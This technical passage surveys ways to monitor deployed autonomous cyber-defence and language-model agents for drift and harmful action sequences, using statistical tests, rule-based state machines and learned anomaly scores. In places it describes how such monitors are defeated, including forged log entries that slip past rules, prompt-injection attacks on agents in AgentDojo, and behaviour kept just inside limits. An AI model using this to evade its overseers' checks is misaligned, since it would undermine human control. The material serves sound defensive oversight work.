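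Noise explains much of this. In HalfCheetah, most of the noise comes late in the episode. For some changes, the three standard tests did better with the first 100 steps of one episode than with ten complete episodes, because the extra data added more noise than evidence. In Pendulum, the variance at some steps was up to about 100,000 times that at others, so the plain mean mostly reflected a few very noisy steps.

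The weights can also lead to wrong conclusions. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole in Pendulum, some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and UDT performed poorly. PDT did better with stronger gravity in HalfCheetah, but it could not overcome the extreme weights in Pendulum. With a shorter pole, the average reward rose, but the new tests reported a decline because the heavily weighted steps had got worse. Greenberg and Mannor regard this as useful early warning of a change in the environment, though an owner who cares only about total performance might call it a false alarm. Only a mixed test, which ran PDT alongside standard tests, performed well in every scenario.

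The weighting could hide some declines in cyber defence. Early in a CAGE 2 episode, little usually happens and the reward is fairly steady. Later, a successful Impact reduces the reward by 10 points in one step, so rewards in late steps are likely to be noisy and have small weights. UDT might therefore miss a defender that has become worse only at protecting the operational server. This is an inference from how the weights work, but a mixed test would be a sensible precaution.

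### Setting the threshold by resampling whole episodes

Repeated testing gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. In HalfCheetah, Greenberg and Mannor tested 40 times per episode for 50 episodes. Each time, they looked back over both the last 5 and the last 50 episodes, which makes 4,000 tests per run. The short lookback quickly detected a 30% rise in control cost, while a 10% rise required the long one. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a healthy agent would almost certainly trigger one. Dividing that 5% by 4,000 would prevent this but make the tests far too strict, because neighbouring tests share nearly all their data.

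Their solution, called BFAR (Bootstrap for False Alarm Rate control), finds the right threshold by simulation:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the trusted record, allowing repeats, and join them into one long artificial run. Keeping the episodes whole preserves the dependence between their steps.
2. Carry out every test that the monitor would carry out during such a run, and calculate a p-value for each.
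3. Keep only the smallest p-value.
4. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that 5% of the smallest p-values fall below it.

About 5% of runs with a healthy agent should then contain an alert. Each p-value comes from a finite number of resamples, which limits how small it can be. With 999 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If more than 5% of the artificial runs reach 0.001, the threshold is also 0.001, and no live p-value can fall below it. Greenberg and Mannor's program checks for this and reports an error.

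In the experiments, the false alarm rate was close to 5% for every test on all three tasks. Each estimate came from 100 runs, so a true rate of 5% could easily have appeared as 2% or 9%. About 300 trusted episodes were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably in HalfCheetah. The calculation took about half an hour for each task and test, and an owner would need to do it only once, before deployment. A rate of 5% per 50 episodes means a false alarm about every 1,000 episodes.

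### Applying the method to a live network

BFAR requires independent episodes. CAGE 2 meets this requirement because it resets the network before every episode. A live network never resets, and the median dwell time is 14 days, so a single intrusion can affect two weeks of results. If the owners treat each day as an episode, results from days within the same intrusion are strongly correlated.

In an invented example, 10% of days are bad, meaning that many service minutes are lost, and the monitor alerts if five of the last seven days were bad. If bad days occurred independently, about one seven-day window in 5,700 would trigger an alert. If they came in 14-day campaigns, about one window in 12 would. BFAR would shuffle the days, which breaks up the campaigns, and set its threshold as if bad days were independent. The owners would then get frequent alerts about a healthy defender.

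If episodes were longer, most campaigns would fit within one. But if each episode lasted a month, recording 300 of them would take 25 years. Greenberg and Mannor suggest that their approach can also work for systems that never reset, if the owner has records from other instances of the same system. A company with 25 similar sites could collect 300 site-months in a year. However, the sites would have to run the same policy on comparable networks, and a new exploit could hit all of them in the same week.

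Planted attacks fit the method better. If each attack starts from a reset practice network and lasts a fixed number of steps, the episodes are close to independent. An owner could record 300 test attacks against the approved defender, calculate the threshold, and then plant new attacks regularly. This is an inference, because Greenberg and Mannor did not test a cyber defender. These tests would also measure performance on the practice network, which can differ from the live one.

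### Tests that allow continuous checking

BFAR controls false alarms over a run of fixed length, while anytime-valid tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs and however often people check it. These tests work like a bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. The monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by an e-value after each observation. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing is wrong. By Ville's inequality, if the defender is healthy, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

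Suppose an approved defender contains at least 90% of planted attacks, and its owners want to detect a failure rate of 30%. Each failure multiplies the stake by 0.3 / 0.1 = 3, and each contained attack multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9 = 0.78. Four failures and five contained attacks raise the stake to about 23, which is enough for an alert. The results need not be independent, as long as each attack has at most a 10% chance of succeeding against a defender that has not declined, regardless of earlier results. Owners can make this plausible by drawing each attack at random from a fixed list.

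This simple bet is slow to detect a decline after a long healthy period. After 100 attacks with the approved 10% failure rate, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.00001. If the failure rate then rises to 30%, an alert takes about 95 more attacks, compared with about 20 for a fresh stake. This delay matters because changes rarely happen at the start of deployment, as *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) points out. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that addresses the delay by combining bets that start at different times, while still limiting false alarms. CUSUM avoids the problem by never letting its sum fall below zero, but it controls the average time between false alarms, so they accumulate over the years.

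Owners who cannot state an acceptable failure rate could use a conformal test martingale. It ranks each new score, such as the minutes lost that day, among earlier scores and bets that the ranks will stop being evenly spread. Its false-alarm guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely if nothing has changed. Scores from after a change also gradually join the pool of earlier scores and make the new behaviour look normal, as with a rolling baseline. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* describes a version that compares new scores with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for the set's limited size.

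Exchangeability can fail badly in practice. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) used a conformal test martingale to decide when to adjust forecasts of quantities such as electricity use, traffic and weather. With a 5% limit on false alarms, about 7 of 135 runs should have raised one. All 135 raised at least one alarm, although the researchers had added no faults to the data. On artificial scores that were independent of each other, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

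Real weather and traffic can change, so some of those alarms may have been justified. Han and Qu therefore fed the whole forecasting system artificial data with no drift. Alarms still occurred in all 60 runs, so the system's own scores were not exchangeable even without drift. The test did not identify which part of the system was responsible. E-detectors, which are anytime-valid relatives of CUSUM, also raised alarms in all 135 runs on the real data. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that a system that adapts can amplify the dependence in its monitor's scores. The same problem might affect a cyber defender that keeps learning, or a frozen one whose automatic response changes the next day's results.

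*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports only the false alarm rates measured on test data, because it does not prove that the formal limit on false alarms holds when a monitor keeps reusing one reference set. The reference set also has to match the current model. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) simulated replacing one language model with a smaller one, with a target of at most 10% missed cases. Calibrating on the new model's scores gave a miss rate of 8.9%, while reusing the old model's scores gave 15.4%. None of these studies involved a cyber defender. Before relying on any of the methods, an owner should run the complete monitor on fault-free data for as long as it will run in service, as Han and Qu advise.

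Some methods do not assume exchangeability. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests a model's predictions of what will happen next, given what has happened so far. For a cyber defender, one such prediction might be that Remove clears a machine at least 90% of the time when the attacker lacks root. The monitor could bet against this prediction just as it bets on planted attacks, provided someone later determines whether the machine was clean.

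Sometimes nobody can establish that a decision was right. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) uses e-values to estimate, from noisy evidence alone, how many of an agent's decisions were correct. The method allows decisions to depend on each other in any way and lets the owner stop collecting evidence at any time. In a simple version, each decision has an e-value, e, that grows with the evidence that the decision was wrong. The average of max(2 − e, 0) over all decisions is then an upper estimate of the share that were correct. If 80 of 100 isolations have an e-value of 1, meaning no evidence either way, and the other 20 have values of 2 or more, the estimate is 80%. The estimate is an upper bound on average over many such records, but for a single record it can fall below the true share.

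Cho and colleagues tried their approach on two Claude models that were speeding up a Python package, where timing the code repeatedly can show whether a change helped. A cyber defender isolates a machine once, and if that prevented an attack, there may be nothing left to measure. With no evidence about any of its isolations, the upper estimate would be 100% and the lower estimate zero.

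## Checking the order, timing and combined effect of interventions with rules

Outcome tests can detect a decline only after some harm has occurred. A monitor can alert earlier to harmful sequences that people can describe in advance. For example, a defender may restore one machine so often that it never returns to service. It may isolate both of two servers that back each other up, or isolate the machines behind a service one by one until too few remain to run it. A written scope such as SecODD's could permit each of these actions individually, so the monitor also needs rules that cover several actions together.

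### Four kinds of rule

The limits in these examples are invented.

| Kind | Rule | What the monitor has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Restore a server only after another security tool has reported a compromise on it | Which servers have such a report |
| Deadline | A person must confirm each server isolation within 30 minutes | When each unconfirmed isolation began |
| Repetition | Do not restore the same machine three times within six hours | The times of recent Restores on each machine |
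| Cumulative effect | Never isolate both servers of a redundant pair at the same time | Which servers are out of service now |

When the defender proposes an action, the monitor can check it against the rules on order, repetition and cumulative effect, and block it if it breaks one. The monitor can't block a missed deadline, because there is no action to block. It needs a timer for the deadline rule, and when the time runs out it can only alert somebody or release the server.

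The rules also need different software. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods, notes that a simple logic about past events can express a deadline counted in steps. A rate over a rolling window generally needs a richer language that supports arithmetic.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) expresses rules in a logic that handles both, and checks them with an existing program called MonPoly. One rule flags the third use of the same device within six hours. Given a log with uses at hours 0, 2 and 5 and more widely spaced ones later, MonPoly flagged only the use at hour 5. The repetition rule in the table is the same rule with "Restore" in place of "use". Another rule requires an authorisation no more than eight hours old. MonPoly accepted an action six hours after the authorisation, flagged the same action at 40 hours, and accepted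 it again after somebody renewed the authorisation. The researchers wrote these logs themselves, so the test shows that software can check such rules, but not how often the rules would catch a real fault.

### One rule as a finite-state machine

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when a listed event occurs. The rule on redundant pairs needs four states for a pair of servers, A and B. Each cell below gives the next state.

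| Current state | Isolate A | Isolate B | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in service | Only B in service | Only A in service | No change | No change |
| Only B in service | No change | Violation | Both in service | No change |
| Only A in service | Violation | No change | No change | Both in service |

The fourth state, Violation, lasts until a person resets the machine. Here is an invented log, starting with both servers in service.

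| Time | Action | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Isolate A | Only B in service |
| 09:12 | Remove malware from a laptop | Only B in service |
| 09:30 | Release A | Both in service |
| 09:41 | Isolate B | Only A in service |
| 09:44 | Restore a laptop | Only A in service |
| 09:50 | Isolate A | Violation |

The defender also isolated A at 09:00, which was harmless because B was running. The isolation at 09:41 was harmless too, because the defender had released A eleven minutes earlier. A count of isolations can't distinguish these two from the harmful one at 09:50. If the monitor checks each action before it takes effect, it can hold that last isolation while A is still online.

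This state machine will be wrong if it reads only the defender's actions. If server A crashes, it still records both servers as in service and accepts the isolation of B. The monitor has to track crashes, maintenance and manual changes by staff as well. It should also treat a server as out of service while a Restore is running.

If an attacker controls both servers, isolating both may be the right response, even though it violates this rule. An attacker who knew the block was absolute could also rely on it to keep one of the servers online. Pausing the second isolation until a person decides is probably safer than forbidding it.

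### State machines and drift checks in MI9

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitoring framework for language-model agents that compiles rules into finite-state machines. A rule can specify events, their order and a time limit. In the paper's example, a manager has to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of an agent starting it, or the state machine may report a violation. For isolating an infected machine, approval soon after the action would work better than approval beforehand, because malware could spread during the wait. Rules typically cover fewer than ten events, partly so that people can audit them.

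MI9 keeps separate state machines for each agent, which would be a poor fit for a network with several defenders. If one defender isolated server A and another isolated server B, neither defender's state machine would reach a violation. Each pair of servers needs a state machine that receives the actions of every defender. MI9 mentions policies that span several agents but gives little detail on how to check them.

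The paper also states that records arriving too late can cause missed violations but never false alarms. This is hard to reconcile with its own example. If the manager approves in time but the record of the approval arrives too late, the state machine will wrongly report a missing approval.

Alongside the rules, MI9 checks for drift by comparing an agent's recent behaviour with a separate baseline for each of its goals. It compares the frequency and order of events using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their mean. Unlike KL divergence, it stays finite when the agent takes an action that never occurred in the baseline. For measurements such as response time, MI9 uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks old and new values together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher. MI9 treats drift as a risk factor, not a violation.

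Separating baselines by goal would help less with a cyber defender, because its goal may always be to protect the network. It would still need a separate baseline for each type of situation.

The evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios, mostly from pharmaceuticals, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and law. They included 149 prompt injections (instructions hidden in the text an agent reads), 148 attempts to extract data from a model, and 362 scenarios with no attack. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, while two combinations of existing monitoring tools detected 93.98% and 68.52%. MI9 scored much lower, 0.578 out of 1, on stopping violations before they were complete.

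These figures are weak evidence that the state machines work. Google's Gemini models generated the scenarios, wrote the governance logs and calculated the scores. The reported false positive rate is the share of all detections that were false alarms, so an owner cannot use it to work out how often a healthy agent would trigger an alert. The study included no live systems and no defensive actions such as isolating a machine. Wang, Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs validation in production.

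### Limiting bursts of interventions

A burst rule limits the total number of interventions in an hour, whatever their targets. It is meant to detect a sudden large excess, whereas CUSUM, described earlier, adds up small excesses over many hours.

Suppose an approved defender averages 2 interventions an hour and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. The probability of at least k interventions in an hour is

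P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ e⁻² × 2ⁱ / i!

where the sum runs over i from 0 to k − 1. For k = 8 the probability is about 0.0011. A year has 8,760 hours, so a rule that alerts at 8 or more would give about 10 false alarms a year.

This rule counts interventions within each clock hour, so it would miss five just before ten o'clock followed by five just after. The monitor could instead count the interventions in the previous 60 minutes each time the defender acts. Even with nothing wrong, that count would rise from seven to eight and raise an alarm about 60 times a year, although some of these alarms would belong to the same burst. Raising the limit to nine would reduce the false alarms to about 15 a year.

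The real number of false alarms is probably much higher because interventions cluster within attacks. In the next example, the defender still averages 2 interventions an hour over the year, but it makes 1 an hour in quiet hours and 11 an hour during attacks. Counts in each type of hour follow a Poisson distribution, and the monitor counts the interventions in each clock hour.

| Type of hour | Share of the year | False alarms a year with one limit of 8 | Separate limit | False alarms a year with separate limits |
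|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 90% | Fewer than 1 | 6 | About 5 |
| Under attack | 10% | About 750 | 21 | About 4 |

The single limit would produce about 750 false alarms instead of 10, nearly all of them while the defender was responding to an attack as approved. Separate limits reduce the total to about 9. They also flag a quiet hour with six or seven interventions, which the single limit would miss.

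The monitor must use information that the defender does not control, such as alerts from a separate intrusion detector or incidents declared by staff, to decide whether an hour counts as an attack hour. Otherwise, a defender that misclassified a nightly backup as ransomware would raise its own limit. An attacker could also set off alerts to raise the limit, so attack hours still need one.

Separate limits do not remove all clustering, because some attacks are much larger than others. If the variance of the counts in attack hours is well above their average, the Poisson calculation will set the limit too low. The owners can instead set the limit from recorded attack hours, but this takes many hundreds of them because such high counts are rare. In the example, an approved defender reaches a count of 21 in about one attack hour in 200.

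### Limiting the combined effect

A slow sequence can stay below any burst limit. Suppose a web service runs on 20 servers and needs at least 12. Starting at 09:00, the defender isolates one server every 45 minutes and releases none. It never isolates more than two in an hour, but the ninth isolation, at 15:00, leaves only 11 servers and the service fails. A limit on combined effect would count the servers still in service and hold the ninth isolation. If three of the 20 were already down for maintenance, it would hold the sixth, at 12:45.

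Checking the combined effect of interventions requires an up-to-date map of which machines each service depends on. Some dependencies are indirect, so isolating one login server could disable a service even though all 20 of its own servers are running.

The limit also has to cover defensive software that runs separately on every machine. Around the start of May 2026, an update caused Microsoft's Defender anti-malware software to quarantine two DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to decide what to trust. Some users thought their machines were infected. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that the detection was a false positive and that a later update restored the certificates.

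Defender was applying a faulty update here, not drifting from a learned policy, but an autonomous defender could make the same kind of mistake. Two quarantines on one machine would not trigger a burst rule, but an organisation could have used a rule that counts across machines, such as "alert if the same item is quarantined on more than 20 machines within an hour". This rule would have fired at the 21st machine if the update had reached that many of the organisation's machines within the hour.

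### Checking actions before they take effect

A rule's usefulness depends partly on when it fires. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings of 1,931 successful attacks on a language-model agent in AgentDojo, a public security benchmark. Their general rules fired before the final harmful action in 52% of the attacks, only at that action in 18%, and not at all in 30%. In the 18%, a monitor that read the log after the action would have been too late to prevent it.

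Several rule languages can check an action in advance. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule consists of a trigger, a condition and a response. For the redundant pair, the trigger would be a request to isolate a server, the condition that its partner is out of service, and the response to ask a person. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a language for rules about order. Agent-C checks an action while the language model is still writing it and makes the model try again if the action would break a rule.

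| Software | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Code-writing agents | 2.83 ms per check, in runs averaging 25.4 seconds |
| AgentSpec | Household-robot agents | 1.11 ms per check, in runs averaging 9.82 seconds |
| MonPoly | Recorded logs | 52,000 to about 800,000 events checked per second |
| Agent-C | Customer-service agents | 480 seconds per task, compared with 333 without rules |
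| AgentSpec | The same customer-service tasks | 409 seconds per task |

The check itself therefore takes little time. In the customer-service test, however, AgentSpec lengthened each task by 76 seconds, far more than a few milliseconds per check can explain. The added time probably comes from the extra steps an agent needs after a refusal. During an attack, the time a cyber defender takes to find an alternative could matter much more than the time the monitor takes to check a rule. Waiting for a person to approve an action would take longer still.

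Agent-C followed its rules in every run, while the same open model without Agent-C followed them in 38% of ordinary retail tasks. The perfect score is largely to be expected, because the test measured compliance with the same policies that Agent-C enforces. The increase in retail tasks completed within the rules, from 26% to 53%, is more informative because it shows that enforcement did not prevent the agent from being useful.

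None of these tests involved a cyber defender. The nearest equivalent for a defender trained by reinforcement learning would be to remove forbidden actions from the list of available actions before the policy chooses. The log would need to record each removal, because otherwise the defender's second choice could look like policy drift.

A monitor can also check a complete plan before the defender starts it. *CyberLLM* (Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for software in cars. One language-model agent chooses how strong the response should be, another prepares the steps, and a guard examines each step. The guard requires that the objective is on an approved list, that the action serves it, that every input came from an authenticated source, and that the action writes only to trusted places. A separate language model also judges whether the action serves the objective, but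 it can only make the guard stricter. The guard then examines the whole plan for "compositional and temporal safety", but the paper doesn't specify the rules for this.

The evaluation measured how well CyberLLM found 47 planted flaws in the source code of nine car-software modules, so it does not help to fill that gap. Fixed rules found 34% of the flaws, and adding a language model raised this to about 70%. The paper claims that the system never carries out an unsafe action without approval, but reports no test of the guard or the plan check.

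When the guard refuses a step, CyberLLM plans a stronger response. A series of refusals could therefore push the defender towards more disruptive actions, even though the refusals may mean the original response was already unsuitable. A monitor could count refusals and alert a person after the second one.

### Rules depend on a complete and honest log

A rule about earlier events depends on a good record of those events. The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues applied to AgentDojo each require approval before a certain type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending it outside the organisation. The benchmark gives the user no chance to approve anything, so the recorded runs contained no approvals and every risky action broke a rule. A plain list of risky actions would have done equally well. The rules fired on 70.1% of successful attacks but also on 29.3% of 123 harmless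 runs.

The rules were more precise when they used more history. In the banking tasks, replacing the rule on payments with one that flagged only payments to recipients missing from earlier account records reduced the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79% to 70%. By analogy, a rule that flags every Restore would be much less useful than one that flags a Restore on a server with no reported compromise.

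An attacker may be able to forge that history. Adding one line that listed the attacker's account as a known recipient defeated the payment rule in 94% of the runs it had flagged. The researchers changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name came from a lookup that the agent had actually made. The forged line no longer worked in any run, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who compromised the lookup tool itself could still get around the rule. A cyber defender's monitor could take the same precaution by accepting a report of compromise only if it can trace the report to the security tool that produced it. Otherwise, an attacker could write a fake alert into a log and make an unnecessary Restore look justified.

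Ordinary programming errors can also disable a rule. An early version of the software recognised approvals by looking for "ack", short for "acknowledge", in the names of an agent's tools. It found those letters in "slack", so inviting someone to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and disabled every later rule in that run. Correcting the error raised the detection rate in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

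### Sequences that nobody wrote down

Even with a perfect log, rules catch only the behavior they were written to cover. Kekatos and colleagues also tested their general rules on 483 recorded attacks, each made up of steps that look harmless individually. The rules missed 136, all of which ended in a type of action that the rules did not cover, such as editing a spam filter or changing a calendar.

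Asking a language model to write the rules does not solve this. Wang, Poskitt and Sun had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples, and those rules caught 87% of risky programs in new cases. Some failures occurred because the rules followed the examples too closely. A rule against deleting important configuration files might protect the files named in the examples but not similar ones in the same folder. A model asked to protect "the mail servers and the payroll server" could write a rule that leaves out the login server they both depend on.

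A defender can also do harm while staying just inside a limit. If it restored the same server every three and a half hours, it would interrupt that server 48 times a week without breaking the rule against three Restores in six hours. A weekly limit would catch this, but only if somebody had thought to add one. State machines learned from approved logs rely less on people anticipating each problem, because they flag sequences that differ from past behaviour.

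## Scoring unusual sequences with learned models

A monitor can learn from approved logs which sequences are ordinary and score new ones by how unusual they are, instead of checking them against hand-written rules. The idea comes from intrusion detection. In 1996, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, while Unix programs were working normally. They treated sequences missing from the record as a possible sign of an attack.

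A log of defensive actions is also a long list of items from a fixed set, so the same method can work on it. The transition lookup that Samaddar and colleagues tested in CAGE 2 uses a similar principle but examines one transition at a time. Researchers tested the more complex methods described here on vehicles, control tasks and language-model agents, so applying them to a cyber defender is an inference. The defender examples are invented.

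### Windows of recent actions

Suppose an approved log reads Monitor, Analyse, Remove, Monitor, Monitor, Analyse, Restore, Monitor. Sliding a three-action window along it one step at a time produces six entries for the record. Later the defender takes Monitor, Analyse, Restore, Restore, Monitor, which produces three windows.

| Live window | In the approved record? |
|---|---|
| Monitor, Analyse, Restore | Yes |
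| Analyse, Restore, Restore | No |
| Restore, Restore, Monitor | No |

The repeated Restore produces two new windows, and could produce five if each window held six actions, so the monitor should treat neighbouring flags as one event.

A monitor that checks short windows of actions can miss longer patterns. If the approved defender sometimes restored two machines in a row, a monitor with a window of two would not flag a run of four Restores, because every pair in it would be familiar. But longer windows require far more data. CAGE 2 has six types of action if all decoys count as one, which gives 36 possible pairs and 1,296 possible windows of four. If the log also records the target machine, there are 145 choices per step and about 442 million possible windows of four. No approved log could cover enough of them, so the monitor would constantly flag harmless combinations.

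Leaving out the machine names solves that problem, but restoring four servers once each then looks the same as restoring one server four times. A compromise is to record only whether each action has the same target as the last action that had one. That gives ten symbols and 10,000 possible windows of four actions, and still separates a rolling shutdown from a server that never gets back into service.

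### A score from transition probabilities

The window method gives only a yes or no, so a window that occurred once in a million steps counts as fully normal. A Markov chain uses the frequencies as well. It is a model in which the probability of the next action depends only on the current one. If the approved defender used Monitor 1,000 times and followed it with Analyse 200 times, the probability of going from Monitor to Analyse is 0.2. The score for a sequence of n steps is the average log probability:

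score = (1/n) × Σ ln P(a_t | a_(t−1))

where a_t is the action at step t. If Analyse follows Monitor with probability 0.2 and Remove follows Analyse with probability 0.5, the path from Monitor to Remove scores (−1.61 − 0.69) / 2 = −1.15. Four Restores in a row, with a probability of 0.02 each, score −3.91. The lower score is the more unusual one.

The average has to cover a short stretch of the log. If four such Restores occur in a 100-step episode and the other 96 steps average −1.15, the whole episode averages −1.26, which is close to normal. A ten-step window containing all four Restores averages −2.26.

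A low score can also mean that the defender had many good options. If the defender chooses among eight types of decoy with equal probability, every choice scores ln(1/8) = −2.08, although all eight are ordinary. The monitor can correct for this by subtracting the approved policy's average score at the same point, which is also −2.08 here. The difference is zero for an ordinary decoy and strongly negative for an action that the approved policy rarely took.

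### Scoring actions against the defender's observations

Four Restores in a row may be right if the attacker controls four servers. The Markov chain can't account for this, because it scores each action using only the previous one. The monitor therefore needs the probability of each action given what the defender observed.

| What the defender observed | Probability of each Restore | Average score |
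|---|---|---|
| Not taken into account | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| Attacker has root on each of the four servers | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| No sign of compromise on any of them | 0.001 | −6.91 |

Including the observation replaces one ambiguous score with two clear ones, but it requires more data because the model has more probabilities to estimate. With six types of action and 20 kinds of situation, there are 720 instead of 36.

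Owners who kept a working copy of the approved policy can avoid most of this estimation, because the copy supplies the probabilities. If that policy reacts only to its current observation, previous actions add no further information about its next choice, though they still matter for a defender with memory.

A score conditioned on observations can also miss attacks that falsify those observations. If an attacker forges four reports of compromise, the four unnecessary Restores score −0.11, which looks normal. The plain Markov score of −3.91 would still mark the sequence as unusual, so a monitor could calculate both. If only the plain score is low, somebody should check whether the alerts behind the actions are genuine, but if both are low, the policy itself is the more likely cause.

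### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Transition scores penalise any unusual route, even if it leads to the usual goal. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the goal by estimating a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. Behaviour that scores low on that estimated reward is suspicious.

Oh and Iyengar (2019), in *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the probability of a trajectory (a series of situations and actions) is proportional to e^R, where R is its total reward. One extra unit of reward therefore makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Their program starts with a rough reward function and trains a policy to maximise it. It then raises the reward for what the real actor did, lowers the reward for what the trained policy did, and repeats the process until the reward function settles.

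The neural network produces ten estimates of the reward for each action, and each output learns from a different random sample of the data. The normality score is

n = (average of the ten estimates − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

where the mean and standard deviation come from all the recorded behaviour. Oh and Iyengar flagged scores of −2 or below. If rewards average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, an action with an estimated reward of 1.5 scores −2.5 and is abnormal. A cautious version of the detector also requires the ten estimates to agree closely. If they don't, the system could pass the case to a person.

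Oh and Iyengar tested the method on GPS tracks. For ten people in the GeoLife dataset, they learned a separate reward function for each person. The anomalies were other people's journeys and some odd trips that they labelled by hand. For 442 taxi drivers in Porto, they learned one shared reward function and counted trips of over 50 minutes as abnormal, cutting those trips short so that length alone would not reveal them. They report that both versions beat four standard detectors, and that the cautious version had higher precision overall and slightly lower recall. On one trip, the score fell during a strange detour and recovered on the way back. A similar score for a cyber defender could point staff to the particular actions they need to review.

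Another person's journey probably differs more from the normal record than a slightly drifted policy would, so these tests may be easier than the problem a defender's owner faces. The method also needs a simulator in which to run the cyber defence policies it trains. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If the approved log contains no attack on the payroll server, it gives little evidence of how strongly the defender would protect that server.

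Owners of a defender trained by reinforcement learning already know its training reward, although they can't calculate it on a live network. Inferring a reward might be more useful for a language-model defender, whose priorities come from general training and written instructions and aren't defined by a formula.

### OIL-AD's two measures of a decision sequence

*OIL-AD* (Wang, Erfani and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for a simulator. It trains a neural network to imitate the decisions in a log of normal behaviour. The network scores each available action before converting the scores into probabilities, and OIL-AD treats each score as the action's long-term value. The average of these scores, weighted by the action probabilities, serves as the value of the situation. Training also pushes the situation values to rise along each normal trajectory, because a competent actor should be getting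 closer to its goal.

OIL-AD then calculates two features for each window of decisions:

- **Action optimality** measures how far the chosen actions fall short of the best available ones. If the best action is worth 5 at each of four steps and the chosen actions are worth 5, 5, 2 and 5, the shortfall is 3 and the feature is about −3. A perfect window has a value of zero.
- **Sequential association** is the rank correlation between the situation values and time. Values of 1, 2, 4 and 3 give a correlation of 0.8. A steady rise gives 1 and a steady fall gives −1.

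An isolation forest identifies points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. It draws a boundary around the normal windows and classifies anything outside it as abnormal.

The researchers generated the anomalies themselves. Some came from a different policy, such as a long detour or a badly trained lander, and others from random disturbances. The table gives F1 scores, with the best competing detector's scores in brackets. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of alerts that are correct and recall is the share of anomalies that the detector catches.

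| Data | Abnormal share | F1, different policy | F1, random disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 5% | 0.998 (0.964) | 0.980 (0.966) |
| Taxis in Chengdu | 14.3% | 0.804 (0.652) | 0.804 (0.456) |
| Cargo ships and tankers off Australia | 9.1% | 0.396 (0.313) | 0.455 (0.237) |

Removing the second training objective lowered the average F1 over all six tests from about 0.74 to 0.58. But Wang and colleagues tuned every detector for the highest F1, which requires labelled anomalies. An owner who has never recorded a misbehaving defender has no labelled anomalies except any made in a simulator.

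Results were much worse for the ships than for the lander. In both ship tests, more than two-thirds of the alerts were false. The ships had many destinations and no roads to constrain them, whereas the lander always had the same goal. A cyber defender has one general goal, but its normal behaviour varies with the attacker, so detection would probably work less well on it than on the lander.

The assumption that values rise over time also fits cyber defence poorly. It suits a taxi approaching its destination, but when an attacker takes over a server, the defender's prospects get worse even if the defender makes the best possible choice. Sequential association could therefore be low during every serious attack. It might work better if the monitor calculated it only during recovery, after the attacker has stopped gaining ground and each action should bring the network closer to normal.

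### Predicting a safety violation

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) predicts harm directly instead of scoring how unusual a sequence is. It uses an agent's Q-values, which estimate the long-term value of each action, and groups similar situations by sorting those values into bins. With bins of width 5, Q-values of 12 and 3 fall into bins 3 and 1, as do values of 14 and 4, so the two situations count as the same abstract state. Values of 16 and 4 fall into bins 4 and 1, which is a different state.

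At each step, SMARLA lists which abstract states have occurred so far in the episode. A random forest, which combines the predictions of a group of decision trees, uses the list to estimate the probability that the episode will contain a safety violation. The forest learns from episodes labelled safe or unsafe.

| Task | Safety violation | Training episodes | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | The cart moves too far from the centre | 2,200 | 215 |
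| Mountain-Car | The car crosses the left border | 2,200 | 279 |
| Highway driving | The car hits another vehicle | 4,000 | 222 |

Zolfagharian and colleagues report accurate predictions about halfway through an episode, with few false positives. Their monitor alerts when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval reaches a threshold. If 100 trees give an average probability of 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.45, the interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would alert, but one that used the average would wait. The interval measures only how much the trees disagree, and adding more trees narrows it without providing new evidence about the agent.

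SMARLA does not record the order in which an episode passes through abstract states, so two episodes that visit the same three states in different orders produce the same list. SMARLA also ignores abstract states that were absent from its training data. An out-of-distribution monitor would flag those states, so the two kinds of monitor would complement each other.

To use SMARLA on a cyber defender, owners would need many examples of harm. They could generate these in a simulator, labelling an episode unsafe if, for instance, the defender interrupts the operational server more than three times. The defender would also have to provide Q-values, which language models and many reinforcement-learning methods don't produce.

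### Learning an automaton from agent logs

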